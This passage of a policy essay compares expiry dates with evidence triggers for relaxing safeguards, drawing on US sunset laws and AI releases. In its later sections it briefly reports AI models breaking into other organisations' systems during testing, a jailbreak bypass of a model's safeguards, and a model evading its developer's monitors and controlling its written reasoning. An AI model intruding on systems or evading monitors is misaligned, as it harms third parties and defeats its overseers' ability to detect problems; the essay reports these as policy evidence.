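Even the same system can fail when conditions change. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. They argue that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth launch, which took place in unusually cold weather.

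### How much evidence to demand, and for what

Casper and colleagues use the shuttle to criticise a broader demand that governments have evidence before they regulate AI. Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors argued for science- and evidence-based AI policy in the journal *Science* in 2025. An earlier version, which Casper and colleagues quote, argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". It called for research on how much risk AI adds for each kind of danger, and for a plan setting out which policies to adopt under which conditions. This approach would make governments less likely to impose costly restrictions to prevent dangers that never appear.

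Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for instance, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Harms that are hard to measure get less attention, and unprecedented ones have no record. Casper and colleagues also find the proposed research goals so vague that nobody could tell when researchers had met them.

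Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, such as duties to register models, monitor their use and report incidents. They argue that although a lack of evidence can justify postponing a ban, it is a reason to adopt a reporting duty, because such a duty usually costs less and produces the missing evidence. Bommasani and co-authors also favoured monitoring and incident reporting, but Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in either.

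The two sides disagree less about relaxing rules than about adding them. Publishing a model's weights is a major commitment, so it should also require strong evidence. Loosening a classifier is a smaller commitment and needs less proof beforehand, provided that someone watches for harm afterwards. This is a reason to keep reporting duties for some time after relaxing the restrictions they accompany. In the mifepristone case, the FDA would have kept requiring reports from prescribers for a few years under the 2016 rules, even though it considered some of that paperwork unnecessary.

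When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the EU required AI developers to report how people used their models after release and what effects this had. In the other six, a company that relaxed a safeguard could largely decide whether to keep monitoring for harm.

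## What happens when nobody decides

Evidence about a safeguard makes no difference until someone acts on it. If the responsible body does nothing, a safeguard with an expiry date lapses and one without stays in force. Since 2023, two US laws protecting the public from chemical terrorism and cyberattacks, respectively, have lapsed because Congress didn't renew them in time.

### The end of chemical plant inspections

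In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, or CFATS, to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them on site. The programme screened more than 40,000 facilities and classed about 3,200 as high-risk. Those facilities had to meet 18 security standards, accept inspections and have anyone with unescorted access to restricted areas checked for terrorist ties.

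The House of Representatives passed a renewal in July 2023, but the Senate left for a recess of more than a month without a deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. The programme's authority ran out on 27 July.

One senator, Rand Paul, did argue against the programme on its merits. 3E, a company that advises on chemical regulation, reports that he called it inefficient, redundant and a burden on smaller firms, citing a 2021 audit. This was probably a GAO review that looked for overlap among nine federal programmes. Its recommendations included identifying facilities covered by several programmes and clarifying guidance, neither of which required ending CFATS. A trade association that describes 98% of its members as small businesses wanted the programme back. The programme ended without the Senate settling whether Paul was right.

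Four months later, the official in charge of chemical security listed the losses in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023). Inspectors had been making about 160 visits a month and finding security gaps in more than a third of them, and the programme had been vetting about 9,000 names a month. At that pace, it would have carried out about 6,400 inspections and 360,000 checks in the 40 months to the end of November 2026.

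Murray thought the vetting would probably have caught a suspected terrorist in those first four months. The programme's record only partly supports this. It had identified "more than 10" people with possible terrorist ties in about eight years. If it had identified ten at a steady rate, the chance of identifying at least one in any four months would be 34%. It would have to have identified about 17 over the same eight years for that chance to exceed 50%.

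The programme is still lapsed. According to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of DHS responsible for the programme, has never assessed how the lapse affected security. The agency no longer collects inspection data, and it couldn't give GAO the old data in a usable form. So the lapse also removed much of the evidence Congress would need to judge whether ending the programme was a mistake.

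Companies worry most about losing the watchlist checks, because only the government can run them. When the programme ended, it was continuously vetting about 500,000 people, at a cost to the agency of about $500,000 a year. GAO recommended that the agency find a way to offer vetting to companies that wanted it, but the agency disagreed. Its officials had cited privacy problems and uncertainty about how many companies might apply. The staff available for chemical security had also fallen from 214 to 52 in a year.

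### The cyber law that lapsed twice

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to warn the government and one another about cyberattacks. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the law protects companies that share these warnings from lawsuits, antitrust claims and public disclosure. Congress set the law to expire after ten years and has since extended it three times.

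| Expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Lapsed for six weeks, until a law of 12 November restored it |
| 30 January 2026 | Lapsed for four days, until a law of 3 February restored it |
| 30 September 2026 | Congress extended it early, in a stopgap funding law |
| 11 December 2026 | No renewal yet |

The February law was retroactive to the first expiry, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that had shared information during the lapse were therefore eventually protected, but they couldn't have counted on that at the time.

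Hardly anyone in Congress wants the law to end. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes support from both parties for a ten-year renewal, which a House committee approved unanimously. Paul, who now chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants to add a ban on the government pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the law with the agency that shares its initials and ran CFATS. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House put a ten-year extension in its annual defence bill, but the Senate left it out of its own version.

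A legislative staffer quoted in CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) predicted that expiry would cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90%. SecurityScorecard's *Critical Update* (2026), a blog post from a security company, put the actual fall at about 70% but gave no data.

People who run sharing networks saw much less change. Errol Weiss, security chief of the health industry's network, found almost no effect on sharing among its members but found companies less willing to share with the federal government, according to Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*. Michael Daniel, who leads another network and co-wrote the article quoting the staffer's prediction, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers.

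Official counts couldn't easily show whether the lapse reduced sharing. DHS runs a free service that automatically passes warning signs of attacks, such as malicious web addresses, between computers. DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reports that the service carried about 9.9 million items in 2021, 0.8 million in 2022 and 10.3 million in 2024. Most of the fall came from one federal participant leaving, and most of the rise came from one company joining. The law was in force throughout those years, so a drop of 70% or even 90% wouldn't by itself show that a lapse had caused it. The six-week lapse also coincided with a government shutdown, which could have slowed sharing on its own.

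The best-supported conclusion is that a short lapse made companies more cautious with the government but had little effect on sharing among companies that already trusted each other. A lapse that everyone expected to be permanent might do far more harm, because companies would have no reason to hope for retroactive protection.

Both laws lapsed even though industry supported them. A law that restricts AI companies would have fewer powerful supporters as its expiry date approached.

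### How often expiry dates end anything

These two lapses are not typical. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, which abolished state agencies on set dates unless the legislature renewed them. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) reports that 36 states had some version by 1982. States had terminated 271 boards and agencies by then, or about 45 a year. A later count put the total at 325 by January 1989, which suggests that the pace had dropped to about eight a year, perhaps because the first reviews had removed the agencies that were easiest to abolish.

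Texas has one of the longest records of sunset reviews. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, equal to 7% of the number of reviews, and abolished another 54 but moved or merged their work. Since 2001, 80% of the commission's recommendations have become law, so the reviews lead to changes much more often than to abolition.

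If nobody had acted in those 603 cases, the default would have abolished everything under review, including the 93% that Texas legislators chose to keep at least in part. This suggests that an automatic lapse usually ends things that a review would have kept. Agencies have allies who lobby for their survival, though, so the public may not have needed everything that was kept.

Other states did less well. Alabama's legislature seems to have taken on more reviews than it could do thoroughly. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that several states had repealed or replaced their sunset laws by the 1990s, and that research on whether such laws work is mixed.

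Unlike Congress with CFATS, Texas and Colorado also require a review before expiry. In Colorado, a state office evaluates each regulatory agency, and the legislature can then renew it for up to 15 years, according to the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *The Sunset Process*. For the 2015 cyber law, Congress required inspectors general to report every two years, but DHS's inspector general published its last such review on 26 September 2025, four days before the law expired and too late to shape a renewal.

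Surveillance powers show how routine renewal can break down. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2026, Congress extended it by only ten days and then by 45, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that another attempt failed in June with opposition from both parties. The power then expired.

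Expiry did not necessarily stop the surveillance. The government runs the programme under court-approved certifications, and CNAS explains that existing ones may continue during a lapse, although the government can't seek new ones. A legislature that writes an expiry date into an AI law should likewise specify what happens to existing licences, investigations and reporting duties.

### When nobody has to look again

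A safeguard without an expiry date can outlive its purpose, as the clozapine registry did, because nobody has to reopen the question. In 1929, Florida began controlling who could enter the trucking business within the state and what they could charge. The rules ended in 1980 because the state's sunset law set an expiry date for them, and legislators let them lapse after an intensive review, despite strong lobbying by the trucking association. Established truckers defended the rules because they limited competition, and an established AI company might defend a costly safeguard for the same reason.

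Needless restrictions are also harder to notice than lapses. Officials could start counting missed inspections the day CFATS ended. A restriction doesn't stop being useful on a clear date, so critics have to prove that it already has.

CNAS would accept that risk for the 2015 cyber law. It recommends making the law permanent, or at least renewing it for much longer, and leaving Congress to update it through ordinary hearings and amendments. It argues that the expiry date has caused repeated lapses without producing reliable reform. Congress has faced four deadlines in under 15 months, yet the law still doesn't specifically address AI. But a permanent law might not get updated either. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal that would give legislators time to add definitions for newer threats, such as attempts to copy an AI model by training another on its answers.

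### How long a mistake lasts

The formula from the first section compares the loss from relaxing too early with the loss from needless delay. When nobody decides, both losses also depend on how long the default stays in place.

Suppose there is an even chance that a safeguard is still needed, and that going without a needed safeguard does four times as much harm per month as keeping an unneeded one. Call the smaller monthly harm one unit. If the safeguard lapses by default and legislators take two months to restore it, the expected loss is 0.5 × 4 × 2, or 4 units. If it stays by default and nobody reviews it for ten years, the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 × 120, or 60 units. Lapsing is then a much better default, even though it does more expected harm per month.

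If the safeguard stays lapsed for 40 months, as CFATS has so far, the expected loss from a lapse rises to 80 units and keeping the safeguard becomes the better default. The break-even point is 30 months. Expiry dates are therefore reasonable when the legislature can be trusted to repair a mistaken lapse quickly, but usually not when it is often deadlocked.

This assumes that harm builds up steadily. If a safeguard against engineered pathogens lapsed, a single bad month could cause a loss that renewing it would not undo, so it hardly matters how quickly it could be renewed. It is safer for such a safeguard to stay in place by default, even if that means years of needless restriction.

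### What the people in charge gain by waiting

In a legislature, an expiry date gives bargaining power to anyone who can block renewal. The more harm a lapse would do, the more they can ask for. Paul's demand on free speech is unrelated to how well companies share threat information, but the deadline made it worth pressing. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* summarises a study that found state legislatures similarly use sunset reviews to reduce the executive's influence over boards.

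Supporters of a law can also use timing to their advantage, and those who expect to lose the argument next year have good reason to act this year. In November 2026, senior Democrats on intelligence matters tried to revive Section 702 before the newly elected Congress took office, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that they hoped to use the defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme.

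Short extensions suit nearly everyone in the legislature. Supporters avoid a lapse, opponents keep their bargaining power, and nobody has to vote on the substance. But they make things harder for those who have to plan around the law. Murray made this point about chemical companies, which could budget for security years ahead while the programme was stable.

A regulator tends to gain from leaving restrictions alone. If officials lift one and someone dies, the public can trace the death to their decision, but few people will blame them if they keep it and patients or customers go without something useful. A regulator also has an interest in its own programmes, so readers have reason to be careful with the figures that DHS officials gave while asking Congress to restore CFATS. But this interest can fade. In 2023 Murray wrote that every day without the programme was too long, and by 2026 the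 same agency, with a quarter of the staff, was turning down GAO's proposal for voluntary vetting.

Repealing a law is hard, so legislatures usually leave the default in place. At an AI company, a few executives can loosen a classifier the same week they decide to. Keeping a safeguard by default therefore protects the public much less at a company than in law. It keeps the safeguard from lapsing through neglect, but executives who want to loosen it still can.

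When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". To counter this, it began publishing a roadmap of safety goals and promised to report whether it met them. The goals aren't binding. The company can change them, and it promised only to try to avoid making them less ambitious simply because it couldn't meet them. Missing a public goal is embarrassing, so the roadmap helps discourage delay in building safeguards. It does less to discourage relaxing a safeguard too soon, unless keeping that safeguard is also a goal.

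### Whether outside reviewers can force a decision

GAO and the inspector general are independent of the agency they examined, but neither can make it act. The agency turned down GAO's vetting proposal. In 2025 it accepted the inspector general's advice to work out whether its threat-sharing service was worth keeping, but it had not finished acting on a September 2024 recommendation to recruit more participants. The service had 105 participants in 2024, down from 304 in 2020.

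Texas has more success because its reviews come just before a vote that legislators can't avoid without abolishing the agency. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?* explains that the legislature has to pass a bill to keep the agency, typically for another 12 years, and that the recommended changes can go into that bill. Most of the commission's members are legislators, which must also help. Reviewers with no deadline and no votes in the legislature would probably do worse.

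Anthropic thinks that third parties should eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, probably under national regulation. That would give reviewers a power that GAO lacks. If a company needed their agreement before relaxing a safeguard, an unfinished review would leave the safeguard in place, and the company would have a reason to supply evidence promptly. The reviewers would then have a regulator's motive to delay, so they would need a deadline to answer, but the safeguard should stay in place if they miss it.

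### Data that could settle which default costs more

Fresh inspections would provide the most useful evidence on CFATS. Inspectors used to find gaps in more than a third of visits. If they visited about 80 randomly chosen former high-risk sites, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share with gaps from 35% to 50%. At the old pace, those visits would take two weeks. The agency would need new authority from Congress to inspect a random sample, because sites that volunteer are likely to be the more careful ones. Waiting for an attack would be much less informative, since even several years without one would prove little.

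For the cyber law, researchers should count how many companies share warnings and how quickly, because one large participant can dominate the total number of items shared. They could follow the same companies before, during and after each lapse, and compare what those companies share with the government with what they share under private contracts, which depends less on the law. The four-day lapse in early 2026 did not coincide with a long shutdown, but it was probably too short to reveal much.

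To measure the harm done by the opposite default, a government could review a random sample of restrictions that nobody has reviewed for ten years. The share that fail would show how often such restrictions outlast their purpose. Existing examples can't show this, because people study restrictions like clozapine's after someone already suspects a problem. Reviewers would also have to estimate when each failed restriction stopped being useful and how much harm it has done since.

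AI companies could collect comparable data more easily. For each safeguard, a company could record when it first had good evidence for a change, when it made the change, and how many harmless requests it blocked or harmful ones it let through in between. If a company took months to decide to tighten safeguards but days to decide to relax them, outsiders would have good reason to want safeguards to stay in place by default.

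## Which rule fails worse when capabilities or incidents outrun the schedule

Anyone who sets a date or designs a test has to guess how fast the danger will change. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years". Many schedules for relaxing a safeguard, and many attempts to gather convincing evidence, would take longer than that.

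One widely watched measure of AI progress is the time horizon used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report for METR, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they increase about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.1).

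Risk depends on more than the length of the tasks models can complete. It also depends on how many people attempt harm, what other tools they have and how well their targets defend themselves, and any of these can change while models stay the same. But anyone writing a safeguard has to assume some rate of growth, and METR's figure shows what happens to each rule if the danger grows as fast as the models' abilities.

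### How wrong each rule becomes

Suppose the monthly harm a model would do without a safeguard doubles every 3.6 months. A company plans to relax the safeguard in 12 months and allows for the harm to double by then. The harm actually rises tenfold, so the company relaxes the safeguard when the harm is five times what it planned for.

Suppose the company waits for evidence instead. It uses a three-month record, which arrives two months late because incidents take time to discover and analyse. On the day of the decision, the data are two to five months old. Average harm over that period was 52% of the current level, so the company underestimates the danger by a factor of about 1.9.

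The evidence rule does better here, but only if the record describes the model without the safeguard. If the company gathered the record with the safeguard on, and the safeguard stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, the record understates the danger by a further factor of 100. That brings the total error to a factor of about 190, which is far worse than the calendar rule's error.

This comparison makes the fixed date look better than it is, because whoever chose the date also needed an estimate of the danger. If that estimate came from the same record, the two errors would multiply, and the fixed date would be wrong by a factor of nearly 1,000. The fixed date does better only if whoever chose it measured the danger another way, such as by testing the model with the safeguard off. A company with that measurement could also use it in an evidence trigger.

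Fixed dates also work better when they are close. At the same pace, a step planned less than about five months ahead is less wrong than one based on late evidence. A company that takes short steps and sets each date using a fresh estimate could therefore match one that waits for slow evidence.

The company can correct for a delay it knows about. If the danger has been doubling every 3.6 months, the company can multiply the figures in its late record by 1.9, and the remaining error comes from changes in the pace and from chance. It could also revise the calendar for faster growth, but that would mean moving a date other people had planned around.

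Underestimating the rise in harm by a factor of five may not matter. If the harm without the safeguard starts at one-hundredth of the tolerable level, a tenfold rise instead of a doubling still leaves it at one-tenth. If it starts at one-third, a doubling would keep it within the tolerable level, but a tenfold rise would take it to more than three times that level.

### How long the mistake lasts

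After a mistaken relaxation, harm accumulates until somebody restores the safeguard. If the rate of harm doubles every d months, the total after t months is proportional to 2^(t/d) − 1. With d at 3.6, a mistake that lasts a year does about 43 times as much harm as one that lasts a month, compared with 12 times if the rate stayed constant.

The table combines this with the errors above. One unit is the harm the company expected in the first month after relaxing the safeguard, and the figures are rounded.

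| What the company relied on | Danger compared with its estimate | Harm if it restores the safeguard after one month | Harm if it takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date set a year ahead | 5 times | 5 | 220 |
| A late record that describes the model without the safeguard | 1.9 times | 1.9 | 83 |
| A late record made with the safeguard on | 190 times | 190 | 8,300 |

In the first two rows, the speed of reversal matters much more than the trigger. A company that relied on a poor date but reversed its mistake after a month would do 5 units of harm, while one that relied on decent evidence but took a year to reverse would do 83. The first company would still do less harm than the second if it took seven months.

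The exception is the third row, where the company has only about five weeks to restore the safeguard before its absence does more harm than a calendar mistake left uncorrected for a year. So a company that plans to relax a safeguard first and watch closely still needs to know roughly how much harm the safeguard was preventing.

Restoring a safeguard involves noticing the problem, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. The last step can be very quick for a model on the company's own servers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a mechanism at OpenAI that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

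OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also sets time limits. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These limits cover OpenAI's own training and testing, where it can see everything the model does. When a customer misuses a public model, the harm often happens on someone else's computer, and the company may not hear of it for weeks.

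If it takes two months to discover the harm and another month to decide what to do, the mistake does 3.7 times as much harm as one that lasts a month. Discovering it a month sooner would cut the total harm by 40%, while a faster off switch would make almost no difference.

None of this helps much if the model's weights have been published, the legislature is deadlocked, or the first visible sign of harm is a catastrophe. In the last case, the company would have to restore the safeguard based on a capability test or a near miss.

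### Slower and faster growth

METR's estimate of the pace has changed. In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and co-authors at METR (2025) put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, though they thought growth might have sped up in 2024. A company that used that estimate to plan a year ahead would have allowed for a 3.3-fold rise. At the current pace, it would have been wrong by a factor of three, despite using the best figure available.

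The next table repeats the calculation for other doubling times. The fixed dates are still based on one doubling in 12 months, and the accumulated evidence is about the model without the safeguard.

| Doubling time | Actual rise in 12 months | Calendar's error | Late record's error | Harm over 12 months compared with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | None | 1.2 times | 17 times |
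| 7 months | 3.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times | 22 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 5 times | 1.9 times | 43 times |
| 1.8 months | 100 times | 51 times | 3.6 times | 210 times |

The calendar's error grows much faster because the calendar relies on a forecast 12 months ahead, while the record is three or four months out of date on average. When growth matches the plan, the calendar is slightly better. Fast reversal helps in every row.

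The 3.6-month doubling time seems fairly robust as a measure of METR's tests. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change either way would put the yearly rise between 8 and 13 times, and the calendar's error between 4 and 6.5 times. The time horizons themselves were less certain, since a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3, but that matters less here because these calculations use only the growth rate.

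It is harder to settle what a longer time horizon means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If equal growth in task length doesn't mean equal growth in ability, it is even less likely to mean equal growth in danger.

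Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If danger tracks performance in messy real work, the upper rows of the table are more realistic and a fixed date is less reckless than it seems.

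Cyberattacks may resemble the benchmarks more than Naam's research tasks do, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt worked and try again. Attackers can also choose tasks that models are good at. So the slower figures for office and research work are not a safe basis for a schedule that loosens cybersecurity safeguards.

The pace can also change halfway through a schedule. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports an estimate of such a change, which METR considered quite uncertain. Suppose the danger has been doubling every seven months, and growth becomes 1.9 times as fast six months into a 12-month plan. The danger would then rise 5.6-fold over the year instead of 3.3-fold. Five months after the change, an evidence rule would use only data from the faster period, but the scheduled date would not have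 changed.

### When the danger falls faster than planned

A fixed date can also keep a safeguard in place too long. Suppose a company expects the harm that a safeguard prevents to halve in a year, and schedules the relaxation for then. If the harm instead halves every 3.6 months, perhaps because defenders are fixing software quickly or because rival models offer the same help, the safeguard stays in place for 8.4 months after it stops being needed.

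An evidence rule with the same late record would relax the safeguard after about seven months, 3.6 months later than necessary, because the old data now make the danger look about twice as great as it is. That is still nearly five months earlier than under the calendar rule, but the advantage disappears if the company takes five months to start the test. If nobody runs the test, the safeguard could stay for decades, as clozapine's did.

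A record made with the safeguard on is a poor guide here too, because it contains so few incidents. Suppose a company averages two incidents a quarter. It would see one or none in about 41% of quarters even if the danger stayed the same, so one such quarter wouldn't prove that the danger had halved.

If a needless safeguard harms users equally each month, a year of it does 12 times as much harm as a month. If the harm from a mistaken relaxation doubles every 3.6 months, a year of it does 43 times as much harm as the first month. This difference is a reason to err on the side of caution, but it assumes that the blocked work doesn't become more valuable. A more capable model is usually more useful as well as more dangerous. If the value of the blocked work also doubles every 3.6 months, a year of needless delay does 43 times as much harm as the first month.

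In computer security, a better model can find more flaws for defenders to fix, but OpenAI concedes that its cybersecurity safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. Its Daybreak Blue programme removes those safeguards for approved defenders. Such trusted access makes waiting less harmful, because the people with the most to gain from relaxed safeguards don't have to wait for evidence about the general public.

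### When incidents come in a cluster

An incident record can change faster than capabilities do. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their AI systems had been involved in security incidents. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that Meta's disclosure concerned an unfinished model that broke into another organisation's system during outside testing. The disclosures prompted US lawmakers to push harder for an "AI kill switch" bill.

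Unlike a calendar, an evidence rule would respond to any of this without somebody having to intervene. To show with 95% confidence that incidents occur no more than once per 10 million sessions, a company needs 30 million sessions if there are no incidents and about 78 million if there are three. At 10 million sessions a month, three incidents would extend the test from three months to nearly eight.

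The rule could also overreact. One company's disclosure may prompt others to search their own logs and find incidents they would otherwise have missed. If companies discover one in five incidents instead of one in ten, the count doubles without any increase in harm. The company that searches hardest would then keep its safeguards longest, which is a reason to record how hard each company looked as well as what it found.

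Although incidents in testing are weak evidence about how customers misuse a public model, they can be strong evidence that a company has misjudged what its models can do. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained this by saying the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI had monitored only the work it thought most dangerous, and that judgement was out of date.

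### Fable 5's suspension and return

The US government's treatment of Fable 5 was an extreme case of fast reversal. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* records that the order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. Anthropic then removed all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The government was concerned about the bypass that Amazon researchers had found. It cited national security in its letter without giving details, and at first offered Anthropic only verbal evidence.

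Anthropic considered the finding minor because the demonstration it reviewed involved only a few simple, known flaws that other models could also find. Before the launch, outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. This is Anthropic's account, and the company had a commercial interest in playing the finding down. But researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

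If the government's fear had been justified, suspending Fable 5 quickly would have prevented about 87% of the harm from a serious bypass, under the growth assumed above. The model was available for three days before the suspension and returned 22 days after its launch. The estimate assumes that Anthropic would have needed just as long to fix the problem with the model still online.

If Anthropic was right, the order prevented almost no harm, because the help that prompted it was available elsewhere. The model, which the company says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, was unavailable for 19 days. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

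Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks. If one turned up each month and each led to a 19-day suspension, the model would be offline more than 60% of the time. A re-tightening trigger therefore needs a severity threshold, or at least a short deadline for confirming that the finding is serious. Suspending the model for two or three days pending that check would have provided much of the early protection with far less downtime.

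Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, with the new classifier and its extra false alarms during routine coding. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms but set no date or target.

Anthropic also took steps to respond faster to the next jailbreak. It planned a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class. These measures shorten the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do, which is usually where a company can save the most time.

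### Astra's rating and release

OpenAI had a written threshold before it had the evidence about Astra. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

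| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Announced that it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra to the public |

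OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its preliminary conclusion only the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI therefore tightened its rules on suspicion. If it had waited for the final rating, Astra would have spent another 25 days under weaker rules.

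OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence behind the rating. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led exercises, Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

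The release came 27 days after the first warning. At the pace assumed earlier, danger grows by about 19% in that time, so the age of the evidence was not a serious problem. The bigger question was whether the evidence showed the safeguards were strong enough for the more capable model.

On OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so Astra complied about a fifth as often. But the total danger on those tests would still be higher for Astra if each successful jailbreak of it were more than 4.8 times as dangerous as one of Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its fixed set of jailbreak prompts was designed to beat earlier models, which makes those models look worse in comparison. However, the tests ran the model without the classifiers that protect the public version.

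OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had become harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it sometimes succeeded in evading OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to break safety rules, so the overall risk may have fallen. But a trigger for re-tightening safeguards works only if somebody notices the problems. If monitors went from catching 99 of every 100 problems to catching 98, the share they missed would double.

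OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient under its existing framework two weeks after announcing that it needed an approach that went beyond that framework. It could reasonably argue that the old definition of Critical still worked, and that waiting for a full rewrite might have taken months. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework for safety documentation during training. But outsiders had to trust OpenAI to assess its own product under rules it had already called too narrow.

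OpenAI also had a financial interest in the answer, as Fortune (2026) reports that it sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. But according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version of Astra was limited to defensive tasks, such as checking code for security problems, and blocked requests to create exploits. A small group of testers got the most advanced functions first, and approved defenders were to follow through Daybreak Blue.

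OpenAI admitted that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. They could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that had nothing to do with security. *Path to Astra* gives neither a date nor a test for moving from the first testers to Daybreak Blue, so defenders couldn't plan around the change and outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had enough evidence to make it.

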